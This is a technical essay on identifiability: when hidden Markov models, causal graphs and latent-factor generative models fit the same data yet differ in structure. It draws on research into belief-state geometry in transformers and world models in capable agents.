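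That left the problem of deciding when two given chains produce the same output. Ito, Amari and Kobayashi (1992), in *Identifiability of hidden Markov information sources and their minimum degrees of freedom*, solved it completely with linear algebra. The basic tool is a matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ for each symbol x, whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that a machine in state i emits x and moves to state j. If the row vector π gives the probabilities of the starting states and **1** is a column of ones, then

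P(x₁x₂…xₙ) = π T⁽ˣ¹⁾ T⁽ˣ²⁾ … T⁽ˣⁿ⁾ **1**.

Suppose one machine has r states and the other has s. For each string, multiplying each machine's matrices by **1** gives two vectors, which can be stacked into one vector with r + s entries. Increasing the maximum string length by one either adds a new direction to the space these stacked vectors span or adds nothing, and once it adds nothing, longer strings add nothing either. The space has at most r + s dimensions, so it must stop growing by length r + s − 1. If the machines agree on all strings up to that length, they agree on all strings.

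Wieczyński (2026), in *Identifiability of finite-state ε-machines from finite summaries*, traces this bound to work on probabilistic automata. The bound is three symbols for the echo and one-sided machines. The string 110, for example, has probability 3/32 under both.

### The states that forecasts fix

Computational mechanics, a theory of prediction that grew out of the study of chaotic systems, starts from histories instead of machines. It groups histories that give the same probabilities for the entire future, and these groups are called causal states. The stream above has two causal states, the histories ending in 0 and those ending in 1, which correspond to the states of the echo machine.

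If two histories give the same forecasts, they still do after the same symbol is added to each. The current group and the next symbol therefore determine the next group. Machines with this property are called unifilar. The one-sided machine isn't unifilar, because it can emit a 1 in Steady and then either stay there or move to Mixed.

The machine built from the causal states is called the ε-machine. *Computational Mechanics* (Shalizi and Crutchfield, 2001) shows that it is the unique minimal way to sort histories without losing predictive power. Any other sorting that predicts equally well must keep histories with different forecasts apart, so its groups can only subdivide the causal states. Such a sorting therefore needs at least as much memory, measured by the entropy of its states, which is roughly the average number of bits needed to record the current state.

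Travers and Crutchfield (2011) proved in *Equivalence of History and Generator ε-Machines* that one can recognise a finite ε-machine without examining histories, by checking that it is unifilar, that every state is reachable from every other, and that no two states give the same forecasts. Two such machines with the same output are identical apart from the names of their states, so here predictive agreement guarantees structural agreement.

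Wieczyński asks how long the strings must be to establish this. Suppose the next binary symbol depends on the last ten, with a different probability for each of the 1,024 possible contexts. Agreement on strings of 22 symbols is enough, while the general bound requires 2,047. Both figures assume that the probabilities are known exactly rather than estimated from data.

*Divergent Predictive States* (Jurgens and Crutchfield, 2021) says causal states are so named because they capture a process's structure as well as predicting its behavior. But they are defined only by forecasts of an undisturbed stream, so, like the shared forecasts of the coin and the urn, they can't show what an intervention would do. One set of notes on the theory has the more cautious title *Prediction Processes; Markovian (and Conceivably Causal) Representations of Stochastic Processes*.

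### Fewer states to generate than to predict

The ε-machine is minimal only among unifilar machines. The simple nonunifilar source, a standard example, shows how much this restriction can matter. It can be pictured as a machine part that is either sound or worn. A sound part always works for the day, then becomes worn overnight with probability 1/2. A worn part either works and stays worn or fails and is replaced with a sound one, each with probability 1/2. The output is 1 on days when the part works and 0 on days when it fails.

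Two states generate this output, but an observer needs more than two to predict it. After a failure, the new part is certainly sound. Suppose it then works for n days. The probability that it did so and is still sound is (1/2)ⁿ. It could also have become worn after any one of the n days, and each of these possibilities has probability (1/2)ⁿ too. The part is therefore worn with probability n/(n + 1), and the chance of a failure the next day is

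n / (2(n + 1)).

This gives 0, 1/4, 1/3, 3/8, 2/5 and so on, without repeating. Each value of n is a separate causal state, so there are infinitely many. *Bayesian Structural Inference for Hidden Processes* (2013) points out that every unifilar machine for this source needs infinitely many states. The two generating states have an entropy of 1 bit, while *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes* (2014) gives the entropy of the causal states as about 2.71 bits.

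Approximate prediction takes far fewer states. An observer who stops counting at nine days needs only ten, and their forecasts are wrong on fewer than 1% of days and never by as much as five percentage points. Approximate agreement between two learners' forecasts is therefore weak evidence about how many states either one uses.

Ay and Löhr (2008) showed that some hidden Markov models are more concise than the corresponding ε-machine. Ruebeck and colleagues examine a three-state example of Löhr's for streams that tend to repeat. If each symbol repeats the last with probability 55%, the ε-machine needs one bit to record the last symbol. Löhr's machine spends 90% of its time in a state that flips a fair coin, and the entropy of its states is about 0.57 bits. Ruebeck and colleagues found that this isn't minimal either, since their best two-state machine needs about 0.44 bits.

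There can also be more than one smallest generator. For the stream that repeats with probability 3/4, the one-sided machine and its mirror image are both minimal, at 0.92 bits. The mirror image has a state that always emits a 0 instead of one that always emits a 1. Ruebeck and colleagues report a similar tie for a stream that switches symbols with probability 3/4. A preference for small generators therefore can't always identify which machine produced the stream.

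### Belief states in transformers

For an observer who knows the generator but sees only its output, the posterior over the hidden states is called a belief state. The n/(n + 1) for a worn part comes from one. If the row vector η is the current belief state and the next symbol is x, the new belief state is

η′ = η T⁽ˣ⁾ / (η T⁽ˣ⁾ **1**).

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, looked for belief states inside transformers. They trained small transformers to predict the next symbol in sequences generated by hidden Markov models, without showing them the hidden states. They then fitted a linear map from the networks' internal activations to the correct belief states.

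One source, Mess3, has three hidden states, so each belief state is a point in a triangle. The possible points form a fractal, and projecting the network's 64-dimensional activations onto a plane closely reproduced it. When the researchers shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the fitted points collapsed to the centre of the triangle, so the fractal wasn't an artefact of the fitting method.

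Another source emits two random bits and then a third that depends on whether they match. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same forecast for the next symbol. Distances between belief states accounted for 95% of the variation in distances between the network's representations, compared with 31% for distances between next-symbol forecasts. The network's activations therefore contained information about symbols beyond the next one, although the researchers had to combine activations from all its layers to recover it.

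These results don't show which generator, if any, a network has learned. For the stream that repeats with probability 3/4, the probability of Steady is always 2/3 of the probability that the last symbol was a 1. A linear map that recovers the echo machine's belief states can therefore be rescaled to recover the one-sided machine's. More generally, if no state's forecasts are a linear combination of the other states' forecasts, the belief state is a linear function of the forecasts. Two equivalent generators that both meet this condition will fit the activations equally well.

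Good forecasts don't require this layout either. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer with hand-set weights that predicts the three-bit source perfectly without representing its belief states linearly. Training, however, seems to favour the linear layout.

Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations*, found a different geometric pattern midway through a one-layer transformer, after the attention step that combines information from earlier symbols. The belief-state pattern appeared only after the next step. A forum post, *toy transformers may represent belief state geometry*, reports that a small transformer also kept more belief information than the minimal predictor needs. It dropped the information that could no longer help prediction only when its capacity was limited enough.

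*Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where two ways of storing beliefs support exactly the same forecasts. Five independent hidden processes jointly determined each symbol. A network could track all their combinations together, which takes 242 dimensions, or track each process separately, which takes 10. In the trained network, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the activations, whereas joint tracking was expected to need 135. When the researchers added noise that made separate tracking less accurate, networks still tracked the processes separately at first and added dimensions later.

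All these sources are artificial. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) had one language model write ordinary text while nudging its activations in one of eight directions. The directions were arranged in a ring, and the active one occasionally changed to a neighbour. A new 110-million-parameter transformer trained on the text identified the active direction 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for an ideal observer that knew the whole process. A linear fit to the ideal observer's belief states had an R² of 0.49, where 1 is perfect. A control network, trained on text whose direction could jump anywhere, reached 0.41 on the same documents, so most of the fit seems to come from recognising the current direction and only a little from learning the ring structure. The first transformer's average activations for the eight directions still matched the ring's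 true order better than any of the other 2,519 possible orders. The control network's activations did not favour the true order.

*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested six existing language models without further training. Each model was given sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov models, 30 of which were newly designed and so unlikely to be in the training data. The models' forecasts improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. Over the last 5,000 letters, linear fits to the belief states reached peak R² values of 0.83 to 0.99.

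The researchers also changed the activations at the last ten positions to match the belief state from a different history. The models' forecasts moved towards those implied by the new belief state, but inserting a random belief state didn't have this effect. This is better evidence than a linear fit alone that the models use the information. However, for three of the four families of sources, fits were also surprisingly good on sequences with only short-range patterns, though usually not as good as on the real sequences. The researchers also couldn't establish whether the belief information that doesn't affect the next symbol influences later predictions.

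## Causal models that fit the same data

A causal model specifies which variables influence which others, so it also predicts the effects of interventions. Two causal models agree structurally if they have the same arrows between the same variables. Models with different arrows can fit the same observations equally well, just as the coin and the urn do until someone forces the first draw. Experiments can settle many of these disagreements. But two models can predict the same result for every experiment and still differ on what would have happened in a particular case if someone had acted differently.

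### Two lamps on a panel

Every minute, two lamps on a control panel switch on or off at random. Lamp X is on half the time. When X is on, lamp Y is on with probability 0.8, and when X is off, Y is on with probability 0.2. Both lamps are therefore on 40% of the time, both are off 40% of the time, and each is on alone 10% of the time.

One engineer thinks a faulty wire transmits X's state to Y correctly 80% of the time. Another thinks the wire runs from Y to X, which fits equally well because Y is also on half the time and X matches it with probability 0.8. A third thinks a hidden controller sets both lamps to one of the four combinations, with the probabilities above. The three models give every record of the lamps the same probability, so watching the panel will never change the odds between them.

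The engineers could learn more by forcing a lamp on:

| Model | Chance that Y is on after someone forces X on | Chance that X is on after someone forces Y on |
|---|---|---|
| Wire from X to Y | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Wire from Y to X | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Hidden controller | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Neither test identifies the right model in every case. For example, if forcing X on has no effect on Y, there could still be a wire from Y to X or a hidden controller.

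The panel could also have both a hidden controller and a wire from X to Y. Given the observations, the chance that Y is on after someone forces X on could then be anything from 0.4 to 0.9. X would have been on anyway in half of all minutes, and Y is on in 80% of those, which contributes 0.4. In the other half, the records don't show what Y would have done with X on, so these minutes could contribute anything from 0 to 0.5.

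### Graphs that observations cannot separate

With more variables, some observations do constrain the arrows. Two graphs whose arrows never form a loop are Markov equivalent if they can produce the same set of probability distributions. Verma and Pearl (1990), in *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models*, gave a criterion for this. As *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) states it, two such graphs are equivalent exactly when they have the same links, ignoring direction, and the same colliders. A collider is a variable that receives arrows from two others that are not linked to each other.

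Suppose three lamps A, B and C stand in a row, and each lamp matches its neighbour with probability 0.8. The graphs A→B→C, A←B←C and A←B→C have the same two links and no collider, so they are equivalent. In all three, A and C match 68% of the time, but once B is known, knowing A doesn't help predict C.

The graph A→B←C has the same links, but B is a collider, so the pattern of dependence is different. For example, if A and C are independent and B comes on when they match, A alone gives no information about C, but A and B together determine it. An observer can therefore rule this graph in or out without touching the lamps.

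Three variables allow 25 graphs without loops, which fall into 11 equivalence classes. The largest class contains the six graphs in which every pair of variables has a link. None of these has two unlinked causes of the same effect, so observations alone give no information about the order of the causes. *Equivalent Causal Models* (2020) points out that equivalent models agree only partly about which variables are upstream of which, and need not agree at all about the equations that connect them.

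### Seeing, doing and imagining

A structural causal model gives an equation for each observed variable in terms of other variables and hidden inputs, together with a probability distribution for the hidden inputs. An intervention replaces a variable's equation with a fixed value. Such a model can be used to answer three kinds of questions, which Judea Pearl arranged in a hierarchy of seeing, doing and imagining: what an observer will see, what will happen after an intervention, and what would have happened in a case whose outcome is already known (a counterfactual question).

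*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of a drug that looks helpful but is harmful on average. About 74% of patients who take it survive, compared with 32% of those who don't. But only 25% would survive if everyone took it, compared with 40% if nobody did. The drug saves people with a natural resistance to the disease and kills everyone else. Doctors prescribe it mostly to patients with a symptom that only resistant people develop, so the patients who take it are mostly those it helps. A model in which the drug helps people in general could fit the observed survival figures equally well.

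Bareinboim, Correa, Ibeling and Icard prove that information at one level is almost never enough to answer every question at a higher level, a result called the causal hierarchy theorem. The step from seeing to doing has no exceptions, because every structural causal model has another that gives the same observations but a different result for some intervention. If the variables depend on one another, a single hidden cause can account for all the dependence, as the controller does for the lamps. If they are independent, a hidden dependence can cancel out in the observations.

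For example, suppose half of all patients take a treatment, and half of the treated and half of the untreated patients recover. In one model, separate coin flips determine who takes the treatment and who recovers. In another, each patient has two hidden coins and takes the treatment if they match. With the treatment, a patient recovers if either coin shows heads. Without it, a patient recovers only if the first coin shows heads. Both models fit the data, but if everyone took the treatment, half would recover in the first model and three-quarters in the second, so a treatment can affect recovery even when the two are uncorrelated.

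Experiments can settle every counterfactual question about X and Y in exceptional cases, such as when Y always copies X exactly. In the theorem, "almost never" means that a model drawn at random from a smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception. A learner that favours short programs gives some exact rules positive probability, so we can infer less from the theorem about how often such a learner will meet an exception.

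*A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) proves that no statistical test can verify any assumption that would generally let someone infer counterfactual probabilities from experiments. This holds even when the order in which the variables occur is known. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) extends the causal hierarchy theorem to coarse models of detailed systems. A coarse model that matches a detailed one on observations is almost never guaranteed to match it on interventions.

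### Agreement about every experiment

Suppose a trial assigns a treatment X by a fair coin, and each patient has a hidden fair coin U. Y is 1 if the patient recovers. In the no-effect model, Y = U, so treatment makes no difference to anyone. In the reversal model, Y = X xor U, so Y is 1 when exactly one of X and U is 1, and treatment reverses every patient's outcome.

In both models, half of treated patients and half of untreated patients recover. The models predict the same results for every intervention on X, and for interventions on Y, which never affect X. Even a trial with a million patients would therefore give no evidence for one model over the other.

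Suppose a patient had the treatment and died, so that X = 1 and Y = 0. In the no-effect model, U must be 0, and she would have died without the treatment too. In the reversal model, U must be 1, and she would have recovered without it. A third model gives the same trial results but uses one coin for each patient's outcome with treatment and a separate coin for the outcome without it, so she would have had an even chance of recovering without the treatment.

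Ibeling and Icard use an almost identical example and calculate the share of patients who would recover with the treatment but not without it. The share is 1/2 in their version of the reversal model and zero in the no-effect model. It would be 1/4 if the two outcomes were independent.

A court deciding whether the treatment killed a patient would need to know which model is right. If someone invented a test for U, doctors might need to know too. Under the reversal model, they could save everyone by treating only the patients with U = 0, whereas under the no-effect model the test would not help them decide whom to treat. The two models make the same predictions for every experiment on X and Y, but an experiment that also measured U could distinguish them.

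### What can break a tie

*Characterizing and Learning Equivalence Classes of Causal DAGs under Interventions* (2018) extends Verma and Pearl's criterion to experiments. It adds a node to the graph for each intervention, with arrows to the variables that the intervention affects. If observational data are also available, two graphs remain equivalent exactly when their extended graphs have the same links and colliders. For the lamps, an intervention I on X gives I→X→Y in one case and I→X←Y in the other. Only the second has a collider, so the two graphs are no longer equivalent. The intervention only needs to change how often X is on, not fix X completely.

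Differences between environments can also help distinguish the two models, without an experimenter. Suppose that in another building X is on 90% of the time, while Y still matches it with probability 0.8. An engineer who thinks the wire runs from X to Y has to change only the share of time that X is on, while one who thinks it runs from Y to X has to change three numbers: Y is now on 74% of the time instead of 50%, and X is on with probability 0.97 instead of 0.8 when Y is on, and 0.69 instead of 0.2 when Y is off. This is good evidence for a wire from X to Y if buildings usually differ in only a few mechanisms, but both models still fit if every mechanism may change at once.

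Assumptions about noise can help distinguish causal models when there is only one environment. Ibeling and Icard report that observations can fully determine a continuous model if its equations are linear and its noise terms are independent and not Gaussian (normally distributed). Suppose X is uniform between 0 and 10, and Y equals X plus independent noise that is uniform between −1 and 1. The noise in Y has the same spread for every value of X. But X can be anywhere from 4 to 6 when Y is 5, and only from 9.9 to 10 when Y is 10.9. An equation for X in terms of Y therefore needs noise that depends on Y, which the independence assumption rules out. If X and the noise are both Gaussian, equations with independent noise work in both directions, so both models still fit the data.

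The original lamps behave like the Gaussian case, because each can be described as a copy of the other with random errors 20% of the time. If X were on 70% of the time instead, the errors in describing X as a copy of Y would depend on Y, occurring about 10% of the time when Y is on and 37% when it is off. A learner could use this difference to choose between the two directions only if its description language excludes errors that depend on the lamp being copied. Assuming independent noise also rules out the hidden controller from the start.

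### Choosing the direction by compression

In *Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition*, Janzing and Schölkopf (2008) proposed using Kolmogorov complexity to choose between equivalent graphs. Their condition applies even to single objects, such as texts that borrow from one another. It requires the complexity of the collection to equal, up to a constant, the sum of the complexities of the objects, each given the shortest description of its direct causes.

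For two objects, this doesn't give a direction. If x* is the shortest program for x, and y* the shortest for y, then up to a constant

K(x) + K(y|x*) = K(y) + K(x|y*).

The total is the same whichever text came first, so the condition identifies only the Markov equivalence class, as *Formally Justifying MDL-based Inference of Cause and Effect* (2021) explains.

Janzing and Schölkopf add a postulate that the distribution of a cause contains no information about the mechanism that produces its effect. If X causes Y, then up to a constant

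K(P(X)) + K(P(Y|X)) ≤ K(P(Y)) + K(P(X|Y)).

A learner can compare the two sides and choose the direction with the shorter total. For the original lamps, the sides are equal. If X is on 70% of the time, the forward description needs only the numbers 0.7 and 0.2. In the backward description, Y is on 62% of the time, and X is on with probability 28/31 when Y is on and 7/19 when Y is off. A short program can calculate these three numbers from 0.7 and 0.2, although they look more complicated.

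The comparison can provide only limited evidence. Anyone who has P(X) and P(Y|X) can compute both P(Y) and P(X|Y), so neither is much more complex than the whole forward description. The backward total is therefore at most about twice the forward total. If the forward description takes 20 bits, the backward one can be longer by at most 20 bits plus a constant.

A change of machine can easily outweigh such a lead. If it alters each of the four complexities by up to b bits, it can alter the difference between the totals by up to 4b, which is 1,200 bits for a 300-bit interpreter. For a model with only a few parameters, the inferred causal direction can therefore depend on the choice of machine. For the result to be sure to hold after such a change, the distributions would have to take well over 1,000 bits to describe.

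The postulate can also be false. For example, an engineer may design a receiver to suit the signals it will get, so the mechanism contains information about its input.

Kolmogorov complexity isn't computable, so practical methods use substitutes. *Causal Inference by Stochastic Complexity* (2017) uses minimum description length, which measures lengths with a chosen, computable code. The comparison then has a definite answer, but the answer depends on the code. The method also assumes that X and Y have no hidden common cause.

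### What robust decisions reveal

A learner's decisions can also provide evidence about its causal model. Suppose an agent bets each minute on whether Y is on. Someone tells it that they will force X on with probability q and otherwise force Y off. If the wire runs from X to Y, Y will be on with probability 0.8q, and the agent should start betting on Y when q passes 0.625. If the wire runs from Y to X, the probability is 0.5q, and betting on Y is never the better choice. Anyone who sees a well-informed agent switch at 0.625 can calculate that Y has a probability of 0.5/0.625, or 0.8, of being on when X is forced on.

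*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) turned this idea into a theorem. Its agent makes a single decision that doesn't affect the environment, but the best decision must depend on the environment. The agent knows which change has occurred and chooses well after every mixture of local interventions, including interventions on variables it can't observe. A local intervention alters a variable in a way that doesn't depend on the values of the others.

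Under these assumptions, and apart from exceptional parameter values, an optimal agent's decisions determine the arrows and probabilities for every variable upstream of its payoff. The forum post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* gives the intuition that, to keep the payoff high, the agent must account for how the payoff's direct causes affect it, how their causes affect them, and so on.

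If the agent's expected payoff is within δ of the best possible, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to δ when δ is small, and the recovered model may lack some weak arrows. Richens and Everitt also prove a converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to make nearly optimal decisions after such changes.

The premise is demanding, because choosing well after interventions on every variable already requires a great deal of causal knowledge. It is more surprising that one kind of decision can reveal the relations among all the upstream variables, including hidden ones. The theorem also implies that no method that learns only from records of the lamps can guarantee good decisions after every change, because those records don't reveal which way the wire runs.

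### What pursuing many goals reveals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider agents that can pursue many goals in an unchanged environment. The environment has finitely many states, the agent can see the current state, and it can get from any state to any other. Its transition function gives the probability P of reaching each next state after each action. The agent's choices are deterministic, and for every goal with up to n steps, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. One can then recover P from the agent's choices with an error of at most

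√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = 1/2, δ = 0.1 and n = 101, the error is at most about 0.075, so the models recovered from two such agents differ by at most 0.15 on that probability.

The method gives the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. For example, its first action may commit it to either at most k successes in 100 attempts at some transition, or more than k. If a highly competent agent switches between these goals when k is about 30, the transition probability is about 0.3. Goals that concern only the next step don't work. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be optimal at all of them even though its choices don't limit what any transition probability could be.

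They also tested agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's assumption. The average error of the recovered model still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

Even perfect performance at these goals does not determine the direction of every causal arrow. If each state consists of the positions of both lamps, the transition function gives only their joint probabilities at the next step. Almost any such function fits both an arrow from X to Y within that step and an arrow from Y to X. Two agents could therefore achieve every goal equally well and still disagree about the wire. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to changed environments requires more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals does.

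### Replies and extensions in 2026

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that choose at random and can't see the full state, provided δ is below 1/2. It also shows that, for deterministic agents that see the full state, goals that offer a choice between two sequences of steps are enough, with an error on the order of (log n)/n.

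The extension to hidden states depends on whether the goals refer to true states or to observations. Here they refer to true states, so an agent can achieve a goal without knowing that it has. After the first choice, moving at random is optimal. If the goals referred only to observations, an agent that received the same observation in every state could be optimal without knowing anything about the transitions.

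Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, object to the assumption that an agent is competent at every goal. They consider deterministic agents whose actions depend only on the goal and the current state. If such an agent isn't optimal, then for any failure rate below 1 there is some sufficiently long goal at which it does worse. They therefore certify transitions one at a time, using goals that depend on a single transition probability. The error is at most

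1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ).

With P = 1/2 and n = 100, this is about 0.008 for δ = 0.01 and about 0.037 for δ = 0.1. But the certification algorithm takes the true probability as an input, so it can check an agent's model only where the tester already knows that probability.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires an agent to perform well only on average over a set of test goals, and allows it to choose randomly. One version of the paper's bound on the average error is 1.73/√n plus 1.5 times the average regret, plus a term on the order of 1/n. Here n is the number of attempts per goal, and regret is the fraction by which the agent's chance of success falls short of the best possible. With 10,000 attempts per goal and an average regret of 1%, the bound is about 0.03.

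Nayebi also proves that knowing the exact effects of all actions doesn't generally determine counterfactuals. An agent that believes the no-effect model and one that believes the reversal model can therefore both be optimal at every goal in his tests.

When agents see only part of the state, even-odds bets reveal little about their forecasts. An agent that gives an event a probability of 60% and one that gives it 90% will both bet on it. Nayebi shows that one can recover the probabilities by offering the agent a choice between betting on the event and entering lotteries with various known chances of winning.

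He also gives conditions under which two agents' memories determine each other. Both agents must have regret close to zero on the same tests, and each must remember only the distinctions that matter for confident bets in those tests. The tests must also expose each of these distinctions. If one agent also remembers details that never affect its bets, the other's memory need not determine those details.

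## Generative models with hidden factors

A generative model produces images or sounds by drawing hidden factors at random and passing them through a function called a decoder. For pictures of a ball, the factors might be the ball's size and brightness. A model can reproduce the distribution of the pictures exactly without recovering these factors. If the decoder can be any function, infinitely many other sets of factors fit equally well. Learners are guaranteed to find the same factors only if they share assumptions about the decoder, or about how the factors vary from one set of data to another.

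### Rotating the factors

Suppose the ball's size s and brightness b are independent, and each follows a standard normal distribution when measured in standard deviations from its average. A second model uses the factors

v = (s + b)/√2 and w = (b − s)/√2.

This rotates the axes by 45 degrees. The joint distribution of s and b is circularly symmetric, so v and w are also independent and standard normal. The second model's decoder turns v and w back into s and b, then draws the picture as the first model's decoder does. Each picture therefore has the same probability under both models.

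A ball one standard deviation above average in both size and brightness has s = b = 1, or v ≈ 1.41 and w = 0. Raising v makes the ball larger and brighter, and raising w makes it smaller and brighter, so neither factor changes size alone.

Each model's pair of factors determines the other's exactly, but researchers in this field usually also want each factor in one model to match a single factor in the other, though the order and each factor's scale may differ. Structural agreement here means this factor-by-factor match.

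In *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019) apply the rotation argument to variational autoencoders. These are neural networks that learn a decoder together with an encoder, which estimates the factors behind each picture. Khemakhem and colleagues also prove that the factors are unidentifiable in any such model that draws them from the same distribution for all the data, even if that distribution is not normal.

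Linear decoders are an exception. Suppose s and b are uniform between −1 and 1, so their joint values fill a square. Along the rotated axes v and w, the square becomes a diamond. When v is at its maximum, w must be zero, so v and w are dependent and a learner can reject them. As Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023) explain in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, non-Gaussian factors make linear models of this kind identifiable. Independent component analysis (ICA) uses this to recover the factors up to their order, sign and scale.

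### Nonlinear mixing

With an unrestricted nonlinear decoder, non-Gaussianity no longer helps identify the factors. Hyvärinen and Pajunen proved in *Nonlinear independent component analysis* (1999) that there are always infinitely many solutions in this case. An appendix to *The Incomplete Rosetta Stone Problem* (2019) explains their construction.

If two microphones each pick up a mixture of two independent voices, the recordings can be described by two factors. The first is the level at the first microphone. The second is the percentile of the second microphone's level among all moments when the first recorded the same level. This percentile is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, whatever the first microphone recorded, so the two factors are independent. Together they also determine both recordings, but the first factor is still a mixture of the two voices. Starting with the second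 microphone, or with any combination of the two, would give another pair of independent factors that determine both recordings.

In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved a related theorem about any two or more independent factors that have a probability density. Infinitely many transformations leave the distribution of the factors unchanged but make every new factor depend on every old one. For two uniform factors, one such transformation converts each factor to a normally distributed variable, rotates the pair by 45 degrees and converts back. If size and brightness are both at their 84th percentile, the new factors are at their 92nd and 50th percentiles. A nonlinear decoder can invert this transformation before generating the image.

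### The study of 12,000 models

When Locatello and colleagues published this theorem, several variants of the variational autoencoder were supposed to learn "disentangled" factors, one for each feature of the scene, from unlabelled images. The researchers trained six of these variants on seven data sets, with six regularisation strengths for each variant and 50 random seeds for each setting, which made more than 12,000 models.

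On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. Method and regularisation strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest. A poor setting with a lucky seed often scored higher than a good setting with an unlucky one. The researchers also found no reliable way to identify the good runs without labels for the true factors. A follow-up, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), reached the same conclusion with more than 14,000 models and eight data sets.

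This would be expected if the images don't determine the factors. But the models in the study didn't all fit the images equally well, so some of the variation may come from imperfect training. Locatello and colleagues also point out that their theorem covers arbitrary generative models, and that real data may have structure that a learner with suitable assumptions can exploit.

*A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (2026) gives a general way to find out which assumptions are enough. Under fairly broad conditions, if two models fit the data equally well, some transformation turns one model's factors into the other's. This transformation must be compatible with both the permitted factor distributions and the permitted decoders. The 45-degree rotation meets both conditions if the factors are normal and the decoder is unrestricted. A learner can exclude the rotation by restricting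 either the factor distributions or the decoders.

### An observed time or class

Khemakhem and colleagues use an extra observed variable, such as the time or a class label, to restrict the distribution of the factors. Suppose the pictures of the ball come from three days. The variances of size and brightness are 1 and 1 on the first day, 4 and 1 on the second, and 1 and 4 on the third. On the second day, the rotated factors v and w have a correlation of −0.6. A learner that requires independent factors within each day can therefore reject v and w.

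The theorem also deals with nonlinear blends. It assumes that a picture is x = f(z) + noise, where z contains n factors, and that the factors are independent given the extra variable u:

p(z | u) = ∏ᵢ [Qᵢ(zᵢ)/Zᵢ(u)] · exp(Σⱼ Tᵢⱼ(zᵢ) λᵢⱼ(u)).

Each factor has k functions Tᵢⱼ, and their weights λᵢⱼ depend on u. The term Zᵢ(u) makes the probabilities add up to 1. For normal factors with mean zero and changing variance, k is 1, T is z² and λ is −1/(2 × variance). The theorem has four further assumptions:

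- The noise is independent of the factors, and its Fourier transform is almost never zero, so that one can mathematically remove its effect. Normal noise meets this condition.
- The decoder f never turns two different sets of factors into the same noise-free picture.
- The functions T are differentiable almost everywhere, and those for the same factor are linearly independent.
- There are nk + 1 values of u for which the changes in λ from the first value to each of the others are linearly independent.

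The ball has two factors and k = 1, so three days are enough if the two changes in λ from the first day are linearly independent. They are, since the changes are (3/8, 0) and (0, 3/8). If both variances had gone from 1 to 4 to 9 together, the changes would have been parallel, and the rotation would have gone undetected.

To prove the theorem, suppose two models give the same distribution of pictures for every u. After removing the noise, take the logarithm of each model's density and subtract its value on the first day from its value on each other day. The terms for the decoder and for Q don't depend on the day, so they cancel. This leaves linear equations that reduce to

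T(z) = A T̃(z̃) + c,

where the tildes mark the second model, A is an invertible matrix and c is a constant vector. For the ball, the squares of one model's factors are linear combinations of the squares of the other's, plus constants.

This still allows blends. If the decoder is smooth enough and T both rises and falls, as z² does, Khemakhem and colleagues show that A can only reorder and rescale. A similar result holds when k is at least 2. In both cases, each learned factor depends on just one true factor. A learner may list brightness before size, or measure brightness on a stretched scale, but it can't mix the two. But blends remain possible when the factors are normal and only their means change, because rotating the factors and their means together fits just as well.

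In a simulation with five factors and 40 time segments, the factors the new method recovered had an average correlation above 0.95 with the true ones, after each was matched to its best counterpart. Three methods that ignored the segments did much worse. Khemakhem and colleagues originally claimed that the theorem also covered discrete data, but withdrew that claim after finding an error in the proof.

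*I Don't Need u* (2021) notes that the guarantee for a trained network requires unlimited flexibility, infinite data, an encoder that can represent the true posterior, and training that finds the global optimum. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) relaxes the infinite-data requirement. It relates the error in the recovered factors to how far a model's loss is above the minimum, provided the factors vary enough with the extra variable.

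### Concepts that vary across classes

*Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (Zheng, Xie and Zhang, 2025) uses differences in which concepts each class involves, instead of the exponential formula. In its example, sharks have the concepts "predator" and "sleek body", turtles have "shell", and both have "ocean". Comparing the two classes separates the concepts found only in sharks from those of turtles, but it can't separate "predator" from "sleek body", because no class has one without the other.

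Adding a sleek fish that eats only algae would make "predator" identifiable. In general, a concept is identifiable if there is a group of classes in which exactly one class involves it and the others together involve every other concept. Here, the turtle and the algae-eating fish together involve "sleek body", "ocean" and "shell". If every concept that depends on the class meets this condition, two models that fit all the classes equally well agree on those concepts up to order and scale. For concepts that don't depend on the class, such as lighting, the models need to agree only on the group as a whole.

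The theorem also assumes that the concepts are independent within each class and that the learned model uses no more links between classes and concepts than the true one. Its conclusion therefore depends partly on a preference for sparse models.

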